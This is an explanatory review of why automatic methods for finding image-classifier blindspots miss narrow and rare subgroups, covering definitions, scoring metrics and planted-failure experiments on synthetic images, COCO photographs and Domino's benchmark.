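# Why methods for discovering model failures miss narrow and rare subgroups

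## What a blindspot is, how methods look for one, and what makes one narrow

A blindspot is a group of inputs, united by a concept that a person can name, on which a machine-learning model performs much worse than it does on the rest. For example, an image classifier that detects animals can have high accuracy overall and still miss most photographs of zebras. It may also have a narrower blindspot, recognising elephants on their own but missing those that appear with people. Automatic methods that search a model's errors for blindspots find broad groups like "zebras" more reliably than narrow ones like "elephants with people". Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave these two examples in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* and reported this pattern on both synthetic images and photographs, with one exception among the four methods they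 ran on the synthetic images. The pattern could arise partly from how the methods search, how researchers score them, or the smaller number of examples that a narrow group offers to learn from.

Narrow blindspots can matter a good deal in practice. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) describes a well-known model for reading chest radiographs that was substantially worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the images without one are the clinically important ones. If the dataset had recorded which patients had drains, anyone could have computed the model's accuracy with and without them. Datasets often lack such records, and collecting them requires guessing in advance which attributes will matter. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Discovery methods are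 meant to find the failing groups without these records.

### Blindspots and candidate groups

Plumb and colleagues give a definition that most of the later work can share. Let $f$ be a classifier and $D$ a set of labelled images. A blindspot is a subset $B$ of $D$ that is coherent, meaning that a human-understandable concept unites it, and for which

$$p(f, B) \ll p(f, D \setminus B),$$

where $p$ is some measure of performance, such as the share of animal photographs that the classifier recognises. Many papers call the same thing an error slice, and Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a blog post for a general audience, lists subgroup, subpopulation and stratum as near-synonyms for a slice.

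The sign $\ll$ does not specify how much worse performance must be inside a blindspot. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) replace it with a threshold $\varepsilon$ that depends on the application. Performance inside the group must be more than $\varepsilon$ below performance outside it. In their experiments they used accuracy and a gap of 10 points. Plumb and colleagues, in their experiments on photographs, kept only models whose recall was at least 20 points lower inside the blindspot than outside. Some groups would therefore count as blindspots in one study but not the other.

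A discovery method takes the model and the labelled data and returns a ranked list of candidate groups, each a set of inputs. A person then usually looks through each set and tries to say what its members have in common. A candidate may match a true blindspot, part of one, or none.

A blindspot has to be coherent because otherwise a method could return a random handful of the model's mistakes, with an error rate of 100 percent, from which nobody would learn anything. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) listed the inputs on which a model did worst. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the list had little structure. It included a photograph of a squirrel in a tree holding a piece of pizza, and the photograph's official label was "pizza". On a set of Amazon reviews, the worst cases were almost all reviews whose star rating contradicted their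 text.

A high error rate inside a candidate can also mislead because the methods are designed to select errors. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that gets 90 percent of "zebras with people" right. If a method returns only the remaining 10 percent, the user sees a coherent group on which accuracy is zero and may conclude that the model cannot handle zebras with people at all.

### The common procedure

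Most of the methods in the controlled comparisons of 2022 follow the same steps, which Plumb and colleagues set out side by side.

The method first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers a neural network uses to represent it. Inputs the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. The embedding often comes from the last hidden layer of the model being examined. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier, that layer gives 512 numbers per image. Some methods use the embedding from a different network.

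Blindspots can be expected to show up in the model's own embedding because, as Sohoni and colleagues point out, the model's prediction is a fixed function of that embedding. Zebras and other animals carry the same label, "animal". If their embeddings also had the same distribution, the model would have to perform equally well on both. A gap in performance therefore implies some separation between the embeddings, and a larger gap implies more. This does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the separation from a few dozen points, and the argument does not apply to embeddings from another network. It also does not imply that neighbouring points share a meaning a person would recognise. d'Eon and colleagues treat this shared meaning as an empirical regularity that is well supported but poorly understood, and they do not know how far it depends on the details of training.

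Some methods reduce the embedding to fewer dimensions, sometimes to two, usually because clustering tends to be easier in low dimensions. Reducing it to two also lets a person look at it.

Finally, the method divides the space into groups. It may do this by clustering the points or by fitting a model that separates errors from correct predictions. Several methods use a mixture model, which treats the data as drawn from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds and estimates each cloud's position, spread and weight.

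Five methods recur in the literature:

- **GEORGE**, from Sohoni and colleagues, compresses the model's own embedding and splits each labelled class into clusters, which it then uses to retrain the model.
- **Barlow**, from Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, takes its features from a second network, one that its developers trained to withstand small malicious changes to the image, and fits a decision tree that predicts where the first network fails.
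- **Spotlight**, from d’Eon and colleagues, searches the model's own embedding for a compact region of high average loss, no smaller than a size the user sets.
- **Domino**, from Eyuboglu and colleagues, uses embeddings from a network that places images and text in a common space, and fits a mixture model to the embeddings, the true labels and the model's predictions together.
- **PlaneSpot**, from Plumb and colleagues, compresses the model's own embedding to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result with a mixture model.

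*FailureAtlas* (2025) contrasts clustering in an embedding with a newer approach, in which people or large multimodal models first attach descriptive tags to the data and the method then forms groups from the tags. Such a method can directly evaluate the model on examples tagged both "elephant" and "person", provided that the people or models produced both tags. It still depends on a fixed dataset, so it cannot assess a combination that the dataset barely contains.

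### Specificity, rarity and severity

"Elephants with people" differs from "zebras" in more than one respect, and discussions of narrow blindspots often run the differences together.

Specificity is the number of attributes needed to define a blindspot. "Zebras" needs one and "elephants with people" needs two. The count depends on the vocabulary of attributes. Stanford AI Lab describes an audit in which Domino returned a group of racing car photographs on which an ImageNet classifier did poorly. The same group has a specificity of one if the vocabulary includes "racing car", and about two if it has only "car" and "racetrack". Plumb and colleagues count between five and seven attributes in their synthetic images and one or two in their photographs, so "more specific" means different things in the two settings.

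Rarity is how small a share of the data the blindspot makes up. Adding an attribute can never enlarge a group, so specific groups tend to be rare, but the added attribute may exclude very little. Plumb and colleagues give "bicycles without a backpack" as an example of a blindspot. Two attributes define it, so it is as specific as "elephants with people" on their scale. Yet most photographs of bicycles presumably show no backpack, so the group would be nearly as large as "bicycles". A group defined by a single attribute can also be rare. When d'Eon and colleagues examined a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews, their method picked out reviews written in Spanish, which the classifier consistently judged to be negative. Language alone defines that group, and it is rare because nearly all the other reviews are in English.

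Severity is the gap in error rate between the blindspot and the rest of the data. Singla and colleagues offer two quantities that help to keep severity and size apart. For a group $C$ within a dataset $S$, the error rate is the share of the group that the model gets wrong, and the error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group:

$$ER(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{|C|}, \qquad EC(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{errors in } S}.$$

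A large group can have high coverage with only moderate severity. In an example from Singla and colleagues, a standard ImageNet classifier got 31 percent of purse images wrong. The error rate was 42 percent for purses without a visible buckle, and those images accounted for 64 percent of all the errors on purses. It follows that they made up just under half of all purse images, and that the error rate on the others was about 21 percent. This is another two-attribute group that is not rare. If the classifier got every image wrong in a group that made up 1 percent of the purses, that group would be far more severe but would contain only about 3 percent of the errors.

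The properties are distinct, but they influence one another. Training usually minimises average loss, to which a rare group contributes little. Sohoni and colleagues prove for a simple family of linear classifiers that, as a rare group's share of the data goes to zero, accuracy on the worst-off group goes to zero at least as fast. Rarity can therefore cause a failure and also leave a discovery method with few examples of it. Other blindspots have causes unrelated to rarity. A group may closely resemble members of another class, which Sohoni and colleagues call inherent hardness, and such a group can be large. Eyuboglu and colleagues build separate tests for rare groups (1 to 10 percent of a class), groups that break a correlation the model has come to rely on, and groups with unusually noisy training labels.

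The finding about zebras and elephants concerns specificity as Plumb and colleagues measured it, but they describe the harder blindspots as "more-specific/less frequently occurring". Most attributes in their synthetic images take one of two values at random, so each attribute added to a definition cuts the group roughly in half. The effects of specificity and rarity would therefore look alike in this data. If blindspots are harder to find because more attributes define them, a better embedding or a set of tags might help, but if the problem is too few examples, more data is needed.

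### How researchers score a method

Scoring requires a list of true blindspots. Researchers usually obtain one by planting the failures themselves, most often by mislabelling one group in the training data. Write $B_1, \dots, B_M$ for the true blindspots and $C_1, \dots, C_K$ for the candidate groups. Plumb and colleagues start from blindspot precision, the share of a candidate that lies inside a given blindspot:

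$$BP(C_k, B_m) = \frac{|C_k \cap B_m|}{|C_k|}.$$

A candidate belongs to a blindspot if this share reaches a threshold $\lambda_p$. They set the threshold at 0.8 for synthetic images and at 0.5 for photographs, where the task is harder. They deliberately chose an absolute threshold rather than crediting any candidate that does better than chance, because chance is so low for an uncommon blindspot that a very noisy candidate would qualify. They cite results from GEORGE in which as few as one in seven of a candidate's images came from the true blindspot, and a person looking through such a set would struggle to see the pattern.

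Precision alone would reward candidates that are too small. Eyuboglu and colleagues show a case where the blindspot was "people wearing glasses" and the images returned were all of men wearing glasses. As Plumb and colleagues observe, a user could wrongly infer a gender bias. Blindspot recall guards against this by measuring how much of the blindspot the candidates cover, and it pools all the candidates that belong to it:

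$$BR(B_m) = \frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{k:\, BP(C_k, B_m) \ge \lambda_p} C_k\right) \cap B_m\right|}{|B_m|}.$$

With this pooling, a method can return "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately and still receive credit for "zebras", on the grounds that a user could combine the two. There is no similar allowance for merging, the error of returning several true blindspots as one candidate group. If a method combines 40 images of one blindspot with 160 of another, the candidate's precision is 0.8 for the larger blindspot, which is high enough to pass, but only 0.2 for the smaller, which receives no credit.

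The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots whose recall reaches a second threshold $\lambda_r$, which Plumb and colleagues set equal to $\lambda_p$ in their main experiments:

$$DR = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[BR(B_m) \ge \lambda_r\right].$$

The false discovery rate is the share of candidates that belong to no true blindspot:

$$FDR = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_m BP(C_k, B_m) < \lambda_p\right].$$

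The false discovery rate makes sense only when the list of true blindspots is complete. A model trained on real photographs will probably have failures that nobody planted, and a candidate that correctly identified one of them would count as false. Plumb and colleagues therefore report this rate for synthetic images only.

Much of the literature uses a simpler measure, precision-at-10. The method ranks the members of each candidate by how strongly they belong to it, and the score is the share of the top ten that come from the true blindspot:

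$$P_{10}(B_m, C_k) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\left[x_{k,r} \in B_m\right],$$

where $x_{k,r}$ is the member of $C_k$ in place $r$. Eyuboglu and colleagues used it in 2022 and gave each true blindspot the score of its best candidate. *CB-SLICE* (2026) still uses it, with Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight among the methods for comparison, and adds a separate measure of how much of the true group the matching candidate contains. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains the preference for precision: true groups and candidates may split or merge, so any figure for recall depends on the rule for matching them.

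Precision-at-10 and the discovery rate can give different results for the same output. A candidate whose top ten images all belong to a blindspot of 160 images has a perfect precision-at-10, even though it may have missed most of the group. If a blindspot has only six images in the data, precision-at-10 can be at most 0.6.

The choice of measure matters especially for narrow blindspots, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a broad blindspot contains 160 images and a narrow one contains 40. A method returns one candidate for each, and each candidate contains every image in its blindspot plus 15 images that belong to no blindspot. The candidate for the broad blindspot has a precision of 160/175, or 0.91, and passes a threshold of 0.8. The candidate for the narrow one has a precision of 40/55, or 0.73, and fails. The failed candidate counts as a false discovery, and its images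 do not count towards recall, so the narrow blindspot is recorded as undiscovered even though the method returned all of it.

More generally, a candidate that holds a whole blindspot of $n$ images and $s$ strays passes when

$$n \ge \frac{\lambda_p}{1-\lambda_p}\, s.$$

At a threshold of 0.8, the blindspot must have at least four times as many images as there are strays, or 60 images in this example. At 0.5 it needs only 15, so both candidates pass. Both would have a precision-at-10 of 1.0 if the method ranked all the strays below tenth place. If the strays were spread evenly through the ranking, the expected precision-at-10 would again be 0.91 and 0.73.

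This assumes that the number of strays stays the same when the blindspot shrinks. If the number were proportional to the blindspot's size, the narrow candidate would pick up about four strays, and its precision would also be 0.91. The scoring rule disadvantages narrow blindspots only to the extent that the number of strays does not shrink in proportion to the blindspot, which depends on the embedding and on how the method draws its boundaries.

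## Experiments with planted failures in synthetic images

The most controlled evidence about narrow blindspots comes from SpotCheck, a framework that generates simple artificial images and trains classifiers to fail on chosen groups of them. Plumb and colleagues presented an earlier version of the study in the workshop paper *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods Using Synthetic Images* (2022) and published the full study in a journal in 2023. Because SpotCheck builds its images from a short list of features that the researchers control, they can know every group on which a model fails, which is not possible with photographs.

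### How SpotCheck builds images and plants failures

Each image has a white or grey background, either plain or speckled, and can contain up to four kinds of object: a square, a rectangle, a circle and a piece of text. The classifier predicts whether there is a square. Objects can be normal-sized or small, blue or orange, and solid or striped, and there can be one square or two. Objects are placed at random without overlapping.

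For each dataset, SpotCheck starts with the background, the square and one to three of the other objects, and varies six to eight of these features. Each varying feature takes one of its two values with equal probability, independently of the rest, while the other features stay fixed. SpotCheck also records the square's relative position, which is whether it lies above or below the horizontal centreline of the image. SpotCheck does not set this feature directly or count it towards the six to eight, but it can help to define a blindspot.

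A blindspot in SpotCheck is a list of five to seven features with a required value for each. An image belongs to the blindspot if it meets every requirement. One example requires a speckled background, a square, a particular colour for the square, stripes on the square, and text. A narrower example adds a sixth requirement, that the text be orange. "Orange text" counts as two features because text must be present before it can have a colour.

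The researchers planted the blindspots by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on images whose labels were wrong inside the blindspots and right everywhere else. If an image of a striped square fell in a blindspot, it was labeled "no square", so the network learned the wrong answer for that group. The test images were all labeled correctly. The trained models reached about 99 percent accuracy outside their blindspots and close to zero inside them.

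Plumb and colleagues conclude from these accuracies that there is no other coherent group on which a model underperforms. The 99 percent figure alone does not quite establish this, because a blindspot defined by seven features contains about 0.8 percent of the images, and the remaining errors could in principle include an unplanted group of that size. But nearly all of those errors would have to share one combination of features, and the researchers can check the accuracy for any combination because they know every feature that varies. The list of true blindspots is therefore about as complete as such a list can be, and measuring the false discovery rate requires a complete list.

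### Drawing 100 different tests

Plumb and colleagues generated 100 "experimental configurations", each consisting of a dataset, one to three blindspots and the model trained on them. They chose the number of features in the dataset, the number of blindspots and the number of features in each blindspot independently and at random. Seven-feature blindspots can therefore be compared with five-feature ones without the number of blindspots per model also differing systematically between the two groups.

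If researchers plant several blindspots in one model, the same failures may have two correct descriptions. Suppose a model fails on every image that has a grey background or contains a circle. Its blindspots could be "images with a circle" and "grey images without a circle", or "grey images" and "white images with a circle". If the researchers planted the first pair and a method returned the second, its discovery rate at thresholds of 1 would be zero, even though it described the failures correctly. SpotCheck prevents this by requiring any two blindspots in a model to have different values on at least two of the same features.

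Fitting three blindspots into one model under this rule requires fairly long definitions, which is one reason even the broadest blindspots in the study have five features. A blindspot with one feature, such as "images with a circle", would cover half the images, while the broadest ones in the study cover about 3 percent. SpotCheck therefore compares narrow blindspots with narrower ones, and the comparison of "zebras" with "elephants with people" depends on the later experiments with photographs.

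### What the four methods found

Plumb and colleagues ran Barlow, Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot on each configuration. Each method received only the test images with a square and could return at most ten candidate groups. The precision and recall thresholds were both 0.8. The researchers chose each method's main setting on 20 separate configurations. The averages over the 100 configurations were as follows.

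| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The conditions favoured the methods, because the models failed almost completely inside the blindspots and hardly at all outside them, and the images had few features to complicate the search. Even so, the best method missed about one blindspot in eight on average, and Barlow missed more than half.

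Plumb and colleagues introduced their own method, PlaneSpot, in the same study as the test. They tuned the main setting of all four methods on the same 20 configurations, which reduces the risk of an unfair comparison but does not remove it. Domino's low score seems to depend partly on its image-and-text embedding. When the researchers replaced that embedding with the classifier's own and changed nothing else, Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, level with Spotlight, and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

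The methods could return ten candidates when there were at most three blindspots to find, yet their false discovery rates look low because of how the study computes them. It counts only as many of each method's top-ranked candidates as are needed to reach that method's discovery rate, and it excludes configurations in which the method discovered nothing. The rates therefore do not measure how many of ten candidates would be spurious. Excluding those configurations probably helps Barlow most, because with a discovery rate of 0.43 it likely had more of them.

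In the main result for narrow blindspots, three of the four methods covered fewer of the true blindspots as the number of features defining them rose from five to seven. Spotlight was the exception, possibly because its user sets a minimum size for each candidate. Two Spotlight settings with the same average discovery rate behaved very differently. The study plots the trend but gives no table of values.

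Differences in severity cannot explain this decline, because the model's accuracy was close to zero inside the planted blindspots whether their definitions had five features or seven. In ordinary data, a narrow group might be hard to find because the model's accuracy on it is only slightly lower than elsewhere.

Methods also had a lower discovery rate on models with two or three blindspots than on models with one. The discovery rate is the share of a model's blindspots that a method finds, so adding blindspots does not automatically lower it. One reason for the drop is that methods can merge blindspots only when a model has at least two, and merging accounts for a significant part of every method's failures. SpotCheck's requirement that blindspots be distinguishable may add to the difficulty, because, as Plumb and colleagues point out, it makes each new blindspot in a model more closely related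 to the earlier ones. They warn that researchers who plant a single blindspot per model may misjudge how well a method works on models that have several.

Difficulty also depended on which features defined a blindspot, and those involving the relative position of the square were the hardest to find. The classifiers must have detected position to some extent, because they failed on squares in one half of the image and recognised similar squares in the other. But a ResNet averages its features over the whole image just before its last layer, which may leave little information about position in the embedding. Domino's usual embedding is even less likely to reflect position, because the network that produces it was never trained on the mislabelled images.

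The effect of position shows that a group's size is not the only thing that determines whether a method finds it. Among images with squares, requiring the square to lie above the centreline removes roughly half of the images, and so does requiring it to be orange. Two blindspots with the same number of features can therefore be about equally large and still differ in how hard they are to find.

### Why the study cannot separate specificity from rarity

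Since each added requirement halves the group, a blindspot with $k$ independent features contains a share of about

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

of all images. This is 1 in 32 for five features and 1 in 128 for seven.

The methods received only the images with squares, which changes a blindspot's share of the images if the presence of a square is one of its $k$ requirements. Every image then meets that requirement, so the share is $(1/2)^{k-1}$, or 1 in 16 for five features and 1 in 64 for seven. If the definition doesn't mention the square, the shares stay at 1 in 32 and 1 in 128. In both cases, a seven-feature blindspot is a quarter of the size of a five-feature one.

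The scoring rule makes this difference in size matter more, because a threshold of 0.8 allows at most one image from outside the blindspot for every four from inside it. The table applies this threshold to an invented test set with 1,000 images of squares, for blindspots whose definition includes the presence of a square.

| Features in the definition | Share of images with squares | Images in the blindspot | Strays allowed |
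|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 16 | about 62 | about 16 |
| 6 | 1 in 32 | about 31 | about 8 |
| 7 | 1 in 64 | about 16 | about 4 |

A method that swept ten stray images into every candidate would pass with the five-feature blindspot and fail with the other two.

At least three explanations fit the decline from five features to seven. The first is that a blindspot defined by more features is harder to separate from similar images. For each feature in the definition, there is a set of images that differ from the blindspot only in that feature and that the model classifies correctly, so a longer definition gives a method more of these sets to exclude. The second is that the blindspot is rarer, which leaves a clustering algorithm fewer points from which to recognise the group. The third is that the scoring rule allows fewer stray images when the group is small. The study varied the number of features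 and the size of the group together, so its results cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

The researchers could have separated specificity from rarity in two ways with the same framework, but their sampling procedure uses neither. First, they could have made some features take their required value nine times in ten instead of half the time. Adding two of these features to a definition would then leave 81 percent of the group instead of 25 percent, so groups would shrink much less as definitions got longer. Second, since SpotCheck can generate any number of images, they could have built a test set with the same number of images from every blindspot, however specific its definition.

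Some of the decline could also come from relative position, the hardest feature, rather than from specificity in general or rarity. A blindspot's definition can always include relative position in addition to the six to eight features that vary. In a dataset with six varying features, a blindspot defined by seven features must include it, while one defined by five need not. Longer definitions therefore include it more often. Comparing only blindspots that do not involve relative position would show how much of the decline it explains. The experiments with photographs define blindspots by the objects in the picture, not their position, so the similar pattern there must have some other source.

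### Whether mislabelling makes the test unrealistic

Real blindspots rarely arise because someone mislabeled every image in a group. A method might do well on planted failures and poorly on those caused by rarity, resemblance to another class or a misleading correlation, or the reverse. Plumb and colleagues accept that their way of planting blindspots may not be representative, but defend it as the only one they tried that worked reliably.

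To support this, they repeated the planting on 50 further configurations with less drastic methods. In one version, they flipped each label inside the blindspots with a probability of 50 percent, instead of flipping all of them. The models then learned all the intended blindspots in 36 of the 50 configurations. At 30 percent, the highest rate of label noise that Eyuboglu and colleagues had used in their tests of Domino, the number fell to 5. This is probably because most labels in the group are still correct at 30 percent, and a network that minimises its average loss tends to follow the majority.

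They also tried leaving the group out of the training data, which is closer to how a rare group might cause trouble in practice. This did not produce a blindspot in any of the 50 configurations. The models recognised squares in the missing group about as well as elsewhere, presumably because they had learned what a square looks like from images that differed in only a feature or two. Photographs are much more varied than these synthetic images, so the result may not hold for them.

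Reliable planting is especially important for the specificity result. If the models had learned only some of the intended blindspots, the study would have penalised methods for missing failures that did not exist. If narrow blindspots were also harder to plant than broad ones, the discovery rate would have fallen with specificity even if the methods worked equally well on groups of every size. Full mislabelling planted every blindspot, so neither problem can have affected the main experiments.

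The reply shows that mislabelling is dependable, but not that methods behave the same way when a failure has another cause. Full mislabelling forces the network to give opposite answers to images that look nearly alike, so it must represent them differently somewhere before its output. This probably separates the blindspot from its surroundings more sharply than a natural failure would, which helps methods that search the model's embedding, such as Spotlight and PlaneSpot. The discovery rates of 0.79 and 0.88 may therefore be higher than they would be for natural failures.

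The objection applies less to the comparison between five and seven features, because the cause of failure is the same in both cases. It still applies somewhat, because a narrower blindspot contributes fewer mislabelled images to training, and the network might separate it less cleanly in the embedding even while misclassifying almost all of its images.

Planting failures by mislabelling images can also favour some methods over others. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) reports that its method, InfEmbed, outperformed earlier ones on SpotCheck. InfEmbed estimates how much each training example influenced the model's prediction on each test example, then groups test examples with similar patterns of influence. It aims to collect errors that are "wrong for the same reason". In SpotCheck the reason is always a set of mislabelled training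 images from the blindspot, the kind of cause such a method can trace most directly. When a model fails because it had too few relevant examples, there may be no such set to trace.

Other researchers plant failures through a misleading correlation, a common cause of failures in real data. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) adds two artificial marks to medical images. Each mark appears with probability $p$ if the patient has the disease and $1-p$ if not. When $p$ is high, a classifier can learn to rely on the marks instead of the disease, and it will then do worse on patients whose marks do not match their condition. All the labels are correct, and the researchers still know the true groups. But there are only four groups, one for each combination of marks, and each makes up about a quarter of the test images because the test data use $p = 0.5$. These groups are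 far too large to show whether narrow ones are harder to find.

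## Experiments with planted failures in photographs and medical data

The comparison between "zebras" and "elephants with people" comes from a second set of experiments by Plumb and colleagues. They used photographs from COCO, a public collection labeled with which of 80 kinds of object appear in each picture. Eyuboglu and colleagues had built a larger benchmark in 2022 to test their method, Domino. The benchmark covers chest X-rays and brain recordings as well as photographs, and some of its groups are rare even though a single attribute defines them.

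### One object against two

Each classifier in the COCO experiments had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. A less-specific blindspot was a single category within the task, such as zebras. A more-specific one paired such a category with the presence or absence of an object from outside the task, as in "elephants with people", "dining tables with forks" or "bicycles without a backpack". The researchers left out photographs showing two categories from the same task, such as a dog and a cat, so that a model's blindspots could not overlap. They planted the blindspots by mislabelling, as they had in SpotCheck.

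Discovery rates were low even with both scoring thresholds lowered from 0.8 to 0.5. Over 65 configurations with one to three blindspots each, PlaneSpot averaged 0.48, Domino 0.38, Spotlight 0.14 and Barlow 0.09. PlaneSpot had reached 0.88 on the synthetic images with the stricter 0.8 thresholds.

These levels may be partly due to the conditions of the test. Plumb and colleagues think the methods' settings were probably not the best for photographs, since they could not tune the settings for each model. A method also gets no credit for finding failures that nobody planted.

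### Blindspots that the models did not learn

Training on photographs with wrong labels did not always produce the intended failure. Plumb and colleagues generated 90 configurations and kept the 65 in which the model had learned every intended blindspot, using a 20-point gap in recall as the test. The configurations that passed were 26 of the 30 with one blindspot per model, 20 of the 30 with two, and 19 of the 30 with three.

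When a model had several blindspots to learn, it was less likely to learn the narrower ones. The researchers chose between more-specific and less-specific definitions with equal probability. Of the blindspots that models learned, the more-specific ones made up 54 percent in models with one blindspot, 47 percent in models with two and 40 percent in models with three.

This confounded the number of blindspots with their specificity. A narrow blindspot was more likely than a broad one to be alone in its model, and lone blindspots had been easier to find in the SpotCheck experiments. A simple comparison across the 65 configurations would therefore make narrow blindspots look easier to find than they are. It would also understate how much having several blindspots hurts detection, because models with several had a larger share of broad ones.

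Plumb and colleagues removed the confound by training new models with exactly one blindspot each. They first tried to plant each category on its own and succeeded with 22, which became the less-specific group. For the more-specific group, they paired these 22 categories with second objects, drew 60 of the resulting definitions, and dropped 12 that the models failed to learn. All four methods did worse on the remaining 48 models than on the 22, including Spotlight, which had been the exception in the synthetic images. The study plots these results without giving the values, but Domino's decline must have been steeper than PlaneSpot's, because Domino discovered more of the single-category blindspots and about as many of the two-object ones.

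In another 82 models, every blindspot was a single category, and only the number of blindspots per model varied. Discovery rates generally fell as that number rose from one to three, so the same pattern found with SpotCheck also held on photographs when specificity was constant.

### Weighing the COCO comparison

The two groups are small, with 48 models in one and 22 in the other. Each model has one blindspot, which a method either discovers or misses. If a method's true discovery rate is about one half in both groups, the measured difference has a 95 percent margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The discovery rate fell for all four methods, which is some reassurance, but they ran on the same 70 models, so an unlucky draw of blindspots could have affected them all.

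The comparison also does not hold severity constant. In SpotCheck, the models got nearly everything wrong inside every blindspot, while in COCO a model qualified whether its recall was 20 points lower inside the blindspot or 80 points lower. Models sometimes failed to learn the two-object blindspots at all, so they may have learned others only weakly. A method would then have fewer errors to work from, and part of the decline would come from the blindspots being less severe rather than more specific.

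Another weakness probably works in the opposite direction. Plumb and colleagues point out that a model may pass the 20-point test because it fails on only part of the intended blindspot. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of animals outside the blindspot. Inside it, the model misses every image in one subgroup and recognises 90 percent of the rest. The subgroup then needs to make up only 22 percent of the blindspot to produce a 20-point gap:

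$$0.9 - 0.9\,(1 - 0.22) \approx 0.20.$$

A method that returned exactly this subgroup would have described the failure correctly, but it would have covered only 22 percent of the planted blindspot, well short of the required half. Broad categories contain more varied images, so they probably contain more such subgroups. The error would then tend to hide a decline in performance as categories become more specific.

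The same researchers ran a smaller experiment on OpenImages, another large annotated collection of photographs, where the task was to tell birds from other animals. With the recall threshold lowered to 0.3, PlaneSpot again had the highest discovery rate, at 0.61, and Barlow the lowest, at 0.39. But every blindspot was a single kind of bird, such as chickens, so this experiment cannot show whether two-object blindspots are harder to find, and the researchers did not retest that result on any other photographs.

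### Domino's benchmark of rare groups

Domino's benchmark contains 1,235 settings. Each consists of a dataset, a model trained on it and at least one labelled group on which the model performs much worse. Of these, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity in the brain. Eyuboglu and colleagues made the models fail by altering the data in one of three ways.

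In 202 settings, the researchers made a subclass rare by reducing it to between 1 and 10 percent of its class. For example, only one car in fifty might be a vintage car. The labels are correct, but the model does badly on the subclass because it has seen few examples of it.

In 706 settings, the researchers selected the data so that the thing the model had to detect tended to appear with some other attribute, and the planted group breaks that correlation. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues describe one such model, which learned to detect neckties from celebrity portraits in which people with neckties also tended to wear eyeglasses. It correctly classified 99 percent of the people without a necktie, but only half of those who were also wearing glasses. Domino returned a candidate group whose top ten images all showed people with glasses and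 no necktie.

In the other 327 settings, the researchers mislabelled examples in a subclass at a rate of 1 to 30 percent, much lower than the complete mislabelling in SpotCheck and COCO.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also built a parallel set of tests with simulated models, because a real model may have other, unlabelled blindspots that a method finds instead of the intended one. A simulated model generates predictions at random with chosen error rates. On photographs, its predictions were correct 40 percent of the time inside the group and 75 percent outside it, for both positive and negative examples. Its errors outside the group were random, so they were unlikely to form another coherent blindspot.

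Across the 1,235 settings with trained models, Domino identified 36 percent of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Recovery was generally lower for rare groups than for the other two kinds. This held for every embedding tested and for both trained and simulated models. The researchers suggest that a rare subclass is hard to identify because the dataset contains so few examples of it.

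The simulated models strengthen that explanation. They had the same error rates inside the group whether or not it was rare, so differences in severity cannot explain the lower scores. Competing blindspots are also an unlikely cause, because the simulation scattered the remaining errors at random.

### What part the scoring plays

Some of the gap may still come from the measure, precision-at-10. A candidate that consisted of random examples would score, on average, whatever share of the data the true group makes up. For a rare group, this is at most 0.1. Correlation groups are usually larger. If the target and the other attribute each appear in half of the data and have a correlation of $r$, the examples that have one without the other make up a share of

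$$\frac{1-r}{2}.$$

The correlations in the benchmark run from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives shares between 40 and 10 percent, or between 20 and 5 percent if each direction of mismatch counts as a separate group. A poor candidate would therefore tend to score higher on a correlation group than on a rare one, an advantage unrelated to how well the method works.

Later reruns of the benchmark report scores for each kind of group, and not all of them show the same disadvantage for rare groups. Wang and colleagues compared their method, InfEmbed, with Domino in 2023. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) used the 886 publicly available settings, all of them photographs. They tested Domino, Spotlight, PlaneSpot and their own method, MCSD, which looks for images that have high loss and are close neighbours in the embedding. The table gives mean precision-at-10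 on photographs.

| Method | Year of rerun | Rare | Noisy labels | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 2023 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| InfEmbed | 2023 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Domino | 2025 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| MCSD | 2025 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Spotlight | 2025 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| PlaneSpot | 2025 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Rare and noisy-label groups are the fairest to compare because both come from ImageNet, while the correlation groups come from celebrity portraits. Spotlight, PlaneSpot and Domino scored much lower on rare groups than on noisy-label groups in 2023. InfEmbed, MCSD and Domino scored almost the same on both in 2025. Some methods are therefore not hindered when a group makes up only 1 to 10 percent of a class.

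Domino's results differ between the reruns, by 13 points on rare groups. The two teams may have used different settings for Domino, and each was comparing it with a method the team had developed. These are reasons for caution about Domino's absolute scores, but it is less clear why they would distort the comparison between kinds of group.

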